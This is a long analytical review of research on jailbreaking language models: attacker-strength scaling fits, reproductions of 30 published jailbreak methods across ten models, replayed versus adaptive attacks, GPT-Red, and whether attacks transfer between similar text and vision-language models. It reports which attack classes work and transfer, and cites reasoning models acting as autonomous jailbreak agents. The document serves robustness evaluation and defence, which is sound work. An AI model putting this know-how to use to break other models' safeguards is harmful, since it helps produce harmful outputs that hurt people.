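The last figure is doubtful. The paper also lists separate fits for 27 targets. Without the four models the researchers treat as exceptions, the medians of those fits are k = 1.45 and b = +1.23, which would make the success rate at equal scores 77%. Stronger attackers do better in both sets of numbers, but the success rates differ. This matters for the paper's forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve, because the forecast uses the median line. The forecast also assigns humans an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and assumes their skill at attacking matches it.

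The four exceptions are the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which are all much more resistant than their capability would predict. According to the separate fits, an attacker scoring 60% on MMLU-Pro would succeed on about 11% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 93% against Qwen2.5-72B. Yet Llama 2 7B scores only 21% on that benchmark, while Qwen2.5-72B scores 63%. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 models also tend to refuse harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B's developers appear to have trained it against attacks. Later Llama models are closer to the general trend.

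### How much the target's capability matters

The separate curves can't show whether success depends on the gap in capability, as Panfilov and colleagues conclude, or on the attacker's absolute strength. Within one target's curve, the target's score is constant, so subtracting it from every attacker's score changes b but not the slope or the quality of the fit. The attacker's score alone would therefore predict the results equally well.

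The highest success rate any attacker reached fell as the target's capability, measured by its MMLU-Pro score, rose. An S-shaped curve explained 83% of the variation after the researchers left out the four exceptions. But the most capable targets were recent commercial models, whose developers had probably also put more work into safety.

Comparing models within one family is fairer, and the separate fits contain enough information to do it. For an attacker that scores 50%, the predicted success rate is 96% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 85% on the largest (72 billion). The difference is 1.3 logits, whereas the gap formula with the median slope predicts 3.8. Among five Llama models from versions 3.1 to 3.3, the predicted rates run from 52% to 72%, and the 1-billion-parameter model, at 63%, is slightly harder to break than either of the 70-billion-parameter models.

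These comparisons are rough, because rates near 100% are hard to convert into logits reliably. Very small models may also fail to write a usable harmful answer, and that failure is counted as resistance. But *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, using classification tasks, that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. Much of the resistance that Panfilov and colleagues associate with capability could therefore come from safety training. If so, a very capable model with little safety training might be easier to break than the formula predicts.

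### Thirty published methods on ten models

Testers can also keep the attack method constant and let it produce new attacks for each target. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 jailbreak methods into working code. In the original papers' settings, the reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, although individual methods ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. The researchers then ran all 30 methods on ten models, using the same harmful requests and judge.

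Of the 30 methods, 20 succeeded at least 50% of the time on six or more models, and 13 succeeded at least 70% of the time on six or more. The strongest exceeded 90% on as many as eight models.

The models differed much more than those counts suggest. The average success rate over all 30 methods was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 71.4% on Qwen3-14B, but only 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on gpt-oss 120B. Every method succeeded at least 50% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while half never worked on gpt-oss 120B.

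The two most resistant of these models also had the most striking exceptions. On gpt-oss 120B, only five methods worked at least 20% of the time, but one worked 82% of the time and another 51%. On GPT-5.1, six methods never worked, but one worked 94% of the time. That method also worked every time on Qwen3-14B and never on gpt-oss 120B.

Whole classes of method also reversed order between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. On GPT-4, methods that revise their attacks after seeing the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for methods that generate many variants independently. On GPT-5.1, the revising methods succeeded 26.8% of the time and the independent ones 50.9%. An additive model with one strength per class and one resistance per model would miss each of these four averages by 0.54 logits. The order of strength can therefore change between models even when the method is kept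 constant, as it can when the text is kept constant.

Some of the contrast between older and newer models may come from how researchers developed the methods. For 28 of the 30 methods, the published result that Fang and colleagues reproduced was on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The inventors could have tuned their methods on those models, which would give the methods an advantage similar to the one a regenerated attack has on the model it was generated for. GPT-5.1 came out after most of the methods, so their inventors couldn't have tuned them on it.

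The methods also used their original settings, including different numbers of attempts, so their averages partly reflect how many attempts each was allowed. Only six of the 30 methods revise their attacks in response to the target's replies. Another 16 write a single attack per request without any search, so running them afresh on each model is closer to replaying a fixed list of attacks than to using an attacker that adapts.

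### When the two designs disagree

Replaying attacks measures how well a model resists particular texts, while running the same attacker against each model measures how hard the model is to break with a given amount of effort. The second measure includes the effect of whatever the attacker learns along the way. The two designs rank a pair of models differently in the following example.

Suppose model A's developer trained it against known attacks, so a replayed attack rarely works on it, but its refusals reveal which part of the attack it recognised. More of the known attacks work on model B, but its refusals don't reveal this. An attacker starts each goal with a known attack and, if that fails, makes up to nine revised attempts. For simplicity, all revised attempts on the same model are equally likely to succeed, and their outcomes are independent.

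| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attack, one try | 5% | 15% |
| Each revised attempt | 20% | 5% |
| At least one success in ten tries | 87% | 46% |

Model A scores 1.2 logits higher than B in resistance when attacks are replayed, but 2.1 logits lower when the same attacker works on both models. Allowing ten tries widens the second gap but doesn't cause the reversal, since a single revised attempt also works more often on A. A is therefore the better choice for someone worried about people copying attacks from the internet, and B for someone worried about a persistent attacker.

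Revised attacks can succeed far more often than known ones. The research institute AI4I (2026) ran both kinds against two recent Anthropic models. Attacks built from fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed successes came from attacks that another language model rewrote after refusals, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Replaying only the templates would have produced success rates near zero for both models and given little evidence about how they compare against an attacker who adapts.

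Rankings of real models also vary between tests, although the tests usually differ in their tasks as well as their attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but ranked between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests.

Testers can get both measurements from one set of searches if they save the attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The researchers let an early version attack nine models, then replayed the attacks it found on each model against the other eight. The successful attacks didn't always transfer, so the same attacker had found different weaknesses in different models. The attacker's success rates alone would not have shown this, because they don't record whether it broke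 two models in the same way.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as the same attacker. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls et al., 2026) found that automated attacks work better when the target diagnoses why the last attempt failed and a separate model writes the next one. Without access to the target's reasoning, success fell by 6–17%. In that design, part of the attacker changes with every target, and a model that explains its failures well helps the attacker more. To keep the attacker fixed, testers would need to use the same outside critic for every target and give it the same kind of information about each.

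### The limits of a single attacker

A scale based on one attacker gives little information about models that the attacker almost never breaks. Suppose two targets have had equally effective safety training, meaning that both follow the median line, but the first scores 80% on MMLU-Pro and the second scores 90%. An attacker that scores 62%, like the strongest one in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, would succeed on 9% of requests against the first target and 2% against the second. With 50 requests, that is about four successes on the first target and one on the second. An attacker that scores 90% would succeed on 65% of requests against the first target and 31% against the second.

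Both targets would look safe in the weaker attacker's test, although neither would withstand the stronger attacker. If the formula is right, the difference between them comes entirely from capability. To compare safety training, an analyst would have to subtract the capability part of each model's resistance and compare the remainder, −b. But that correction depends on how much capability protects a target, and the comparisons within the Qwen and Llama families suggest that the formula overstates this protection.

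Changing the attacker can also reverse which of two targets appears safer, because the slopes of the separate fits vary from 0.92 to 2.31. For the weakest attacker in the study, the fits predict success on 28% of requests against Qwen2.5-14B and 17% against Qwen2.5-32B, so the larger model appears safer. For the strongest attacker, they predict 90% and 97%, which reverses the order. The fits are too noisy to confirm this particular reversal, but unequal slopes make some reversals likely.

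General capability isn't a dependable guide to an attacker's strength. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models the same instructions to attack nine targets through conversation, without removing the attackers' safety training. DeepSeek-R1 got a maximally harmful answer from at least one target on 90% of 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak instead of carrying it out. A tester who used only Qwen3 235B would have concluded that all nine targets were fairly safe. With all four attackers, the share of requests that got a maximally harmful answer ranged from 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

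Training can also make a model a much better attacker than its general capability would suggest. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites 1-billion-parameter models that were trained as attackers and broke far larger models. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, yet in tests of data theft it kept finding new attacks on hard tasks where GPT-5.5 stalled. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not capture such jumps, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly on newer ones. Wallace and colleagues saw the same problem when only the attacker learned. When attackers and defenders trained together, later attackers were better against nearly all versions of the defender, which is closer to what a single scale of attacker strength requires.

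The choice of attacker can matter more than the choice of target. OpenAI reports that in scenarios from the public prompt injection competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. This difference of 3.6 logits is nearly as large as the gap between the most and least resistant models in the four-model matrix. This difference includes the effect of GPT-Red's repeated access to the target while it refined each attack.

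OpenAI has run GPT-Red on successive models, and the attacker's success rate fell steadily to its lowest on GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for the three versions of that model. The attacker stays the same, but OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. A fixed attacker can therefore become contaminated like any other anchor, even if it writes new text every time, because a model can learn to recognise its style.

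Other tests suggest that the improvement goes beyond familiarity with GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, none succeeded, though the judge wrongly scored one as a success. But some attacks from the later set that Anthropic replayed worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Running a new attacker on GPT-5.6 and its predecessors would be a better check than either replay, because it could adapt to each model and OpenAI wouldn't have trained any of them against it.

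Testers can reduce their dependence on any one attacker by using several of different strengths, including some that developers can't train against. When they add a stronger attacker, running it on some of the older targets too links it to the existing scale. This works best with attack models whose weights stay fixed, because human attackers change as they learn what works on each target.

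## Whether similar models share weaknesses: twenty open-weight models

Attacks found on one model may work unusually well on another because the two models are similar. The four-model matrix contained two blocks of such transfer, but too few models to explain them. The competition's most widely successful attacks worked on up to nine models, but this may be because the attacks were strong rather than because the models were similar. Testing whether similarity explains transfer requires many pairs of models and a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on attacks.

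In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen. They applied 33 known attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and collected ten responses to each attack from every model. An AI judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). Collecting several responses was useful because the scores for nearly one attack in five ranged from 0 to 1.

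Every model faced the same attacks, so "source" and "target" are only roles in the calculation, which covers all 380 ordered pairs of models. Using the same attacks removes any advantage an attack would have on the model it was generated for, but it also means the main results don't show how attacks regenerated for each model behave.

The conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), uses the same 20 models and 33 strategies. Its title makes a stronger claim, because "emerges from" implies causation and "predict" does not.

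### Measuring similarity without attacks

Each layer of a language model represents the text it has read so far as a long list of numbers. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the list at the end of each prompt, 80% of the way through the layers. Lists from two models can't be compared directly, because they may have different lengths and their numbers mean different things. The researchers instead asked which prompts each model represents as close together. For every prompt, they found its 100 nearest neighbours among the other prompts, separately in each model, and calculated

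similarity = (neighbours found in both models) / (neighbours found in at least one model)

If two models share 50 of a prompt's 100 neighbours, their sets contain 150 different neighbours in total, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. If the neighbours were chosen at random, two models would share about one of the 100, for a similarity of 0.005. Few real pairs exceeded 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours.

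Using harmless prompts keeps the measure separate from refusals, but it can also miss differences in how models respond to attacks. When Angell (2026) presented the work, a listener pointed out that refusal training would barely change how a model represents harmless prompts but would greatly change how it responds to attacks. Angell agreed that such counterexamples could exist, but argued that a correlation is more impressive if it appears even with harmless prompts.

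The researchers also chose the 80% point because it predicted transfer best. That choice makes the relationship between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

### Measuring transfer with AUROC

Angell and colleagues averaged each attack's ten scores on the source model. They counted the attack as successful on the target model if at least one of its ten scores there was 0.5 or higher. They then measured how well the source's averages predicted the target's successes, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

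AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target had a higher score on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success had a higher score than every failure. Here is an example with five attacks.

| Attack | Average score on the source | Worked on the target? |
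|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | No |
| C | 0.4 | Yes |
| D | 0.2 | No |
| E | 0.1 | No |

Two successes and three failures make six pairs. A scored higher than all three failures, and C scored higher than D and E but not B. The successful attack therefore scored higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

AUROC depends on the order of the attacks, not on how many of them work. It would be 1 if only A had worked on the target, or if every attack except E had. The success rates in those two cases are 20% and 80%, a difference of 2.8 logits in the target's resistance. A transfer rate reflects both the target's resistance and whether its weaknesses match the source's, while AUROC mostly measures the match. AUROC therefore tests the common scale's assumption that attacks keep the same order of strength on every model.

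Resistance can still affect AUROC through ties. Suppose two models rank 1,000 attacks identically, but 200 of them work on the vulnerable model and only the strongest 50 on the resistant one. For simplicity, attacks that fail all score 0. With the resistant model as the source, 50 of the 200 successes on the vulnerable model outrank every failure, but the other 150 tie with them at 0:

AUROC = (50 × 1 + 150 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.625

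In the other direction, the vulnerable model's scores separate the 50 strongest attacks from the rest, so the AUROC is 1. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which gives 0.81 here. Two equally vulnerable models with the same ranking would get 1. Averaging suits a similarity measure without a direction, but it hides asymmetries like those in the competition. It could also make pairs with similar resistance appear to share specific weaknesses.

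### Similar models never transferred badly

No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROCs. Similar internal representations may therefore help attacks transfer, but they aren't necessary. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. It proves that, in a simple setting, two networks can compute the same outputs through different internal representations. An attack on their shared input can then work on both.

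In the talk, Angell described the correlation as loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else. Model family is an obvious candidate. Models from the same family were more similar, which Angell thought unsurprising because their developers may have trained them on the same data or trained one on another's outputs. Averaging the two directions leaves 190 pairs, 57 of them within a family. Similarity would be a more convincing explanation if it also predicted transfer among the 133 pairs from different families.

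The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues concluded that it gets stronger as models get larger. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama 70B. The six models form 15 pairs, four of them within a family, so a few closely related models could produce much of the trend. Even the full set of 190 pairs contains less information than 190 independent points would, since each model appears in 19 pairs.

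Any two models will partly agree on which attacks are strong, so a raw AUROC can't show whether transfer is specific to a pair. The data would allow a stricter test, in which an analyst estimates each attack's strength from the 18 models outside the pair and then checks whether adding the source's score improves the prediction for the target. A larger improvement for similar models would be evidence of pair-specific transfer.

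According to the conference version, attacks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than attacks that encode the request. Angell and colleagues infer that natural-language attacks such as these exploit representations that models share, while encoded attacks depend on the quirks of individual models. The difference could also reflect ability, because the smallest models may be unable to decode the request. Models of similar ability could then respond similarly to encoded attacks without sharing a flaw.

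### Training one model on another's harmless answers

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues made some models more similar through distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The three teacher–student pairs were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B.

The researchers trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests because, as Angell said in the talk, this kind of training otherwise destroys a model's safeguards. They never sent the teacher a harmful request.

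Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. It went from 0.28 to 0.42 for Gemma and the larger Qwen, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In a control, the researchers distilled one Llama model into another, and the similarity between the two models hardly changed.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose. The researchers selected attacks whose average score on the student passed a threshold, then averaged those attacks' best scores on the teacher. This average increased for all three pairs at every threshold they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. In the talk, Angell called these gains a little marginal, though they were larger for the largest pair. The benefit was clearer for new attacks optimised on the students. These transferred only slightly better than attacks optimised on the original students for the smallest pair, but almost 50% better in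 relative terms for the next pair, and better still for the largest.

This is good evidence that distillation can raise transfer, but weaker evidence that similarity is the reason. The 2025 version states that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, but distillation also changes much else in a model, and transfer didn't rise in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

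The transfer rate could also rise because the set of attacks that pass the threshold changes. Suppose 1,000 attacks are strong on a student. Of these, 300 never work on the teacher and the other 700 work half the time, so the transfer rate is 35%. If the student learns to resist the 300, those attacks drop out of the calculation and the rate rises to 50%, even though the student has no new weakness.

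At least one student, Qwen2.5 7B, became more like its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, by coming to share a defence. Before distillation, a well-known role-play attack had an average score of almost 0.9 on Qwen but did much worse on Llama. After distillation, Qwen often refused it. A listener asked whether Qwen had learned this from Llama or whether any similar training would have had the same effect, and Angell replied that they lacked the evidence to tell.

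Researchers could test whether similarity matters by training two copies of a student on the same instructions, each with answers from a different teacher, and then trying the attacks found on each copy against both teachers. If similarity matters, training should increase transfer to a copy's own teacher more than to the other teacher. A general change in the students would increase transfer to both.

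*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits passed from teacher to student even after the training data had been filtered. In one setting, the student's rate of unsafe behaviour was 20.0 percentage points above that of a control matched for format, but results varied greatly between training seeds. Angell and colleagues tested three pairs with one training setting, so part of the difference between their pairs could be chance.

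### Easy requests

Some requests may be easier to get answered on every model, so attacks would transfer even between models with nothing special in common. The evidence for this comes from an earlier generation of models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran one automated attack on 159 harmful requests and ranked the requests for each model by how many attempts they needed. The models included versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, and the rank correlations for most pairs were between 0.6 and 0.8.

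Agreement of that size is enough to produce a high AUROC. If difficulty followed a bell curve and the target failed on half the requests, correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.79 to 0.89. The 20-model study also varied the attack strategy, so its AUROCs may fall outside that range. Even so, 0.5 is too low a baseline for judging whether two models share a particular weakness.

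Models also share mistakes unrelated to safety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that had neither in common. Whatever leads capable models to make the same mistakes may therefore also explain some of the attack transfer between them.

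### Shared data or a shared training run

Models in the same family can be alike in several ways. Two models may come from the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training, on general text) or from separate runs on the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three runs per dataset. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, which gave 150 models.

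Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The researchers calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated those rates between models, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same run failed on almost the same prompts. Models from separate runs on the same data agreed only slightly more than models trained on different data. This ordering held for all 25 collections. Human labels for a sample of responses from four models also showed more agreement within a run than between runs. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run from the same seed on their own hardware, the new models agreed with the original ones barely more than models from any separate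 run on the same data did.

Which attack worked best was even less stable. Of 91 templates for disguising a request, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on another model from the same run 67% of the time, compared with 27% for models from separate runs on the same data.

General strength doesn't explain the effect of sharing a run. On a subset of prompts that combined the templates with 300 requests, Chang and colleagues estimated the effect of each template and each request on each model, then subtracted both, leaving how well particular templates worked with particular requests. The gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs widened from 0.210 to 0.525. Templates and requests affect unrelated models in similar ways, so removing those effects makes it easier to see the details that only related models share.

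Pretraining data still explained 49% of the variation in models' average failure rates. On the common scale, data could therefore strongly affect a model's resistance while adding little to pair-specific transfer.

These results suggest that the family effect in the 20-model study could instead come from releases built on the same pretrained model, which may share many weaknesses. Two sizes trained separately might share few, even if their developer used the same data for both. This may not hold for larger models, because Chang and colleagues tested none above 1 billion parameters. They also counted failures to refuse, which aren't always harmful answers.

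In *JailBound*, attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B showed no obvious advantage against models from the same family. They worked 35.5% and 49.8% of the time on two much smaller Qwen2.5 models, and between 24.0% and 50.2% of the time on four Llama models. These results come from only one row of the transfer matrix.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) divided possible attacks into a grid and measured the overlap between the cells where different models failed. The overlap was 0.69 for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies, but only 0.48 to 0.55 among three Claude models. This measure rises when both models fail often. Two models that each failed independently in 80% of cells would have an overlap of 0.67. The high figure for Llama and Mistral may therefore reflect low resistance more than shared weaknesses.

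### Similar safety training

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in models' representations, not merely because safety training fails to cover unfamiliar inputs. The comparison of 20 models can't establish this. Safety training also tends to differ between developers, so models from one family may have similar safety training as well as similar representations, and either could make them fail on the same attacks.

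Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that safety training matters. They included a version of Llama 3 8B with a different kind of defence, which acts on the model's internal representations. The ranking of requests by difficulty on this model correlated with the rankings on other models at only 0.3 to 0.5, compared with the usual 0.6 to 0.8. The new defence alone apparently changed which requests were hard.

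Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in their main training with examples from other public sources. The gap between same-run and separate-run models stayed almost unchanged (0.178, compared with 0.175), so the importance of the run doesn't depend on one set of safety data. But all the models within each comparison had the same safety training, which may be partly why even models with different data and different runs correlated at 0.779.

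To separate the two explanations, researchers could apply several kinds of safety training to each of several pretrained models, then replay the same attacks on every combination. Models with the same base should be vulnerable to similar attacks, even when their safety training differs, if representations from pretraining matter most, whereas a larger effect of safety training should produce similar vulnerabilities in models trained the same way for safety.

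### Predicting how vulnerable an untested model is

Similarity can also be useful when its cause is unknown. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used it to estimate a new model's attack success rate from the rates of models already tested. They sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, converted the responses into lists of numbers, and placed models with similar responses close together on a map. They can place a new model on the map after it answers only a few prompts, then predict its rate from the known rates of the other models. Because the method uses only responses, it also works on commercial models whose internal representations outsiders can't inspect.

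Helm and colleagues repeatedly split 79 of the models into 50 with known rates and 29 to predict. With 50 prompts per new model, about 2% of the full set, their combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter with an average precision of 0.94. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the right models at the top, and guessing would score about 0.25.

Most of that accuracy came from the new model's own results. With 50 prompts, the method gave 84% of the weight to the success rate on those prompts, and the map reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points. With five prompts, where the direct estimate is much noisier, the map reduced the error by about 5 points.

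With at least ten prompts, a Rasch model fitted to the same responses did better than the map alone. With five prompts, its average error was 12.5 points, and adding the map and the direct success rate lowered this to 10.8. A common scale therefore provided much of the information the method needed, and similarity between models added some when data were scarce.

Prompts about harmless topics produced a map about as useful as the one produced by prompts from a typical category of harm. Helm and colleagues suggest that the map captures a model's general behaviour rather than its weakness to particular kinds of request. This limits the map's use for studying transfer, because two models may fail equally often but on different attacks. The main measure of success was a keyword check, although its rates correlated at 0.86 with those from an AI judge.

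The same map helped with choosing defences. Helm and colleagues placed an example of a refusal before each prompt, chose the example that worked best on one model, and then tried it on others. On 30 targets, a defence from the nearest model on the map cut the success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defence from another model by the same provider. With the AI judge, the reductions were closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points. Similar behaviour was a slightly better guide than a shared provider, at least for this defence. The defence also made models refuse many harmless requests.

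## Image attacks that do not transfer

The text attacks in the earlier matrices usually worked on at least some models besides the one they were found on. Image attacks can be so specific to one model that a transfer matrix has almost no successes outside its diagonal, which leaves nothing to link the models on a common scale. The clearest case involves vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text. These models commonly combine a vision component that turns an image into lists of numbers, a language model, and a connector that converts the numbers into a form the language model can use.

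Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 vision-language models, all with downloadable weights. They optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus rated each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings from 0% to 100%.

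The first images were each optimised against one of 30 models. Every image worked on the model it was made for, and almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision component or language model. It also made no difference whether the language model had received safety training. Images optimised against eight models at once broke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to break one, but failed on every model outside the group.

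### Where some transfer appeared

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer between nearly identical models. In one test, four models began with the same components and starting values. They trained the first on a basic dataset and the other three on that dataset plus extra data. An image made for the first model raised the average score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

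The other partial success was between versions of one model saved at different points in its training. An image made for the version saved after one pass through the training data scored about 87.5% on that version, and transferred less and less well to later ones. On the version saved after three passes, it scored about 40%, against 30% with no attack. Scores on many models varied by 10 points from random sampling alone, so this difference may be noise.

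A third test found no transfer. The two models again began with identical components, but the researchers trained one model's connector by itself before training it together with the language model. They concluded that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

Images transferred much better when they were generated against more of the target's close relatives at once. With eight relatives, scores on the target came close to the maximum, except when the target was the model whose connector had been trained separately.

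### No successes in 50 tries

Suppose testers find 50 attacks on model X and 50 on model Y, then rerun both sets on both models.

| Source model | Tried on X | Tried on Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 44 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Y | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

With infinite logits, the two cross cells can't go into a least-squares fit. Their confidence intervals are more useful. For no successes in n tries, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

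1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 53.84 = 7.1%

The logit of 7.1% is −2.57, so the attacks are at least about 2.6 logits weaker than the target's resistance, but they could be 5 or 50 logits weaker. A thousand tries without a success would lower the limit to 0.4%, which is still only a bound.

A cross cell also cannot show whether the attacks are weak or the target is resistant. Attacks of strength −5 succeed 0.7% of the time on a target with resistance 0, and so do attacks of strength 0 on a target with resistance 5. In both cases, 50 tries would all fail about 71% of the time.

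The own-model cells show that each set of attacks works on at least one model and that both models can be broken. But if an analyst treats them as ordinary cells, the best additive fit predicts a success rate of 44% in all four cells, which is wrong for each of them.

An own-model bonus fits better. The logit of 44 out of 50 is 1.99, so if we take that rate as exact, the bonus must be at least 1.99 + 2.57 = 4.56 logits. But the bonus has no upper limit, and the two models' resistances can differ in either direction by as much as the bonus minus 4.56. With a bonus of 10 logits, X could be up to 5.4 logits more or less resistant than Y. So even though every cell of the matrix is full, the data limit the gap between the two models no more than if they had no attacks in common.

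Analysts sometimes avoid infinite logits by adding half a success and half a failure to each cell. With this correction, 0 successes in 50 attempts becomes −4.62 and 0 in 200 becomes −5.99, so a target would look 1.4 logits more resistant just because testers tried it more often. A single success in 50 would raise the first figure by 1.1 logits. Any ranking built on these values would depend mostly on the correction and a few chance successes.

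The scores in the image study raise a different problem, because a failed transfer didn't usually bring them to zero. Some of the models answered harmful requests without any attack. Suppose two targets comply with 15% and 30% of plain requests, and an image has no effect on either. The fit would put the first target 0.89 logits above the second, which is a fair measure of how they handle plain requests but not of how they resist image attacks. Testers can guard against this by adding a row of plain requests to the matrix and measuring each attack's strength relative to that row. (The scores are also averages of ratings, so 50% could mean that half the responses were as harmful as possible, or that all of them were middling. They shouldn't be converted to logits as if they were success rates.)

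Without a baseline, an attack can also appear to transfer when it doesn't. Using a keyword check, Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their image attacks transferred. Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the target models a request from the Niu paper without an image, and the model produced nearly the same harmful answer.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for the failures. An attack on a model's representations changes numbers the model computes internally, which another model may use differently, whereas an attack on the input changes something every model receives, such as the text of a request.

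For example, suppose one network computes two internal numbers, a and b, stores them in that order, and outputs the first. A second network computes the same numbers, stores them in the opposite order, and outputs the second. Both networks output a, so any change to the input affects their outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

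The paper's proof generalises this. Write the first network's output as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of H internal numbers for input x and w is the list of weights it gives them. The second network has the same output, but its internal numbers are related to the first network's by a matrix Q. If an attack adds δ to the internal numbers, the outputs change by

first network: w·δ

second network: w·(Qδ)

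The two changes are equal only if the two networks' internal numbers line up in the right way. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack of its size on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H. For H = 4,096, a typical size for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1.6%. Half the time, the attack would push the second network in the wrong direction.

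The experiments began with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random training seed. Attacks that changed the pixels transferred well between classifiers, but attacks that changed a classifier's internal numbers rarely worked on the others. The exceptions were some attacks at the first layer, where the classifiers may not have diverged much.

Language models gave a similar result. Attacks on the internal representations of eight models mostly failed on other models whose representations had the same number of dimensions. Attacks transferred well among 13 fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. A standard measure of similarity between internal representations was above 0.9 for pairs of those versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure was above 0.99 for the related versions but also as high as 0.99 for some independent pairs, so high similarity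 by that measure is evidently not enough for transfer.

The researchers also tried text attacks on 16 vision-language models from the image study's main collection. They optimised each attack on two models and tested it on the other 14, with no images in the input. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across targets, and targets with the same language model as the source tended to be more vulnerable. These models are therefore not resistant to transferred attacks in general, even though image attacks did not transfer between them. Text attacks could put the models on a common scale where image attacks can't, but that scale would measure resistance to text attacks.

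It is less obvious why changing an image should count as an attack on representations, since every model receives the same pixels and, under the proof's definition, changing them is an attack on the input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 version of the work, argues that text reaches different models in a shared form, while each model's connector translates images in its own way. The same change to an image therefore produces unrelated changes in different language models.

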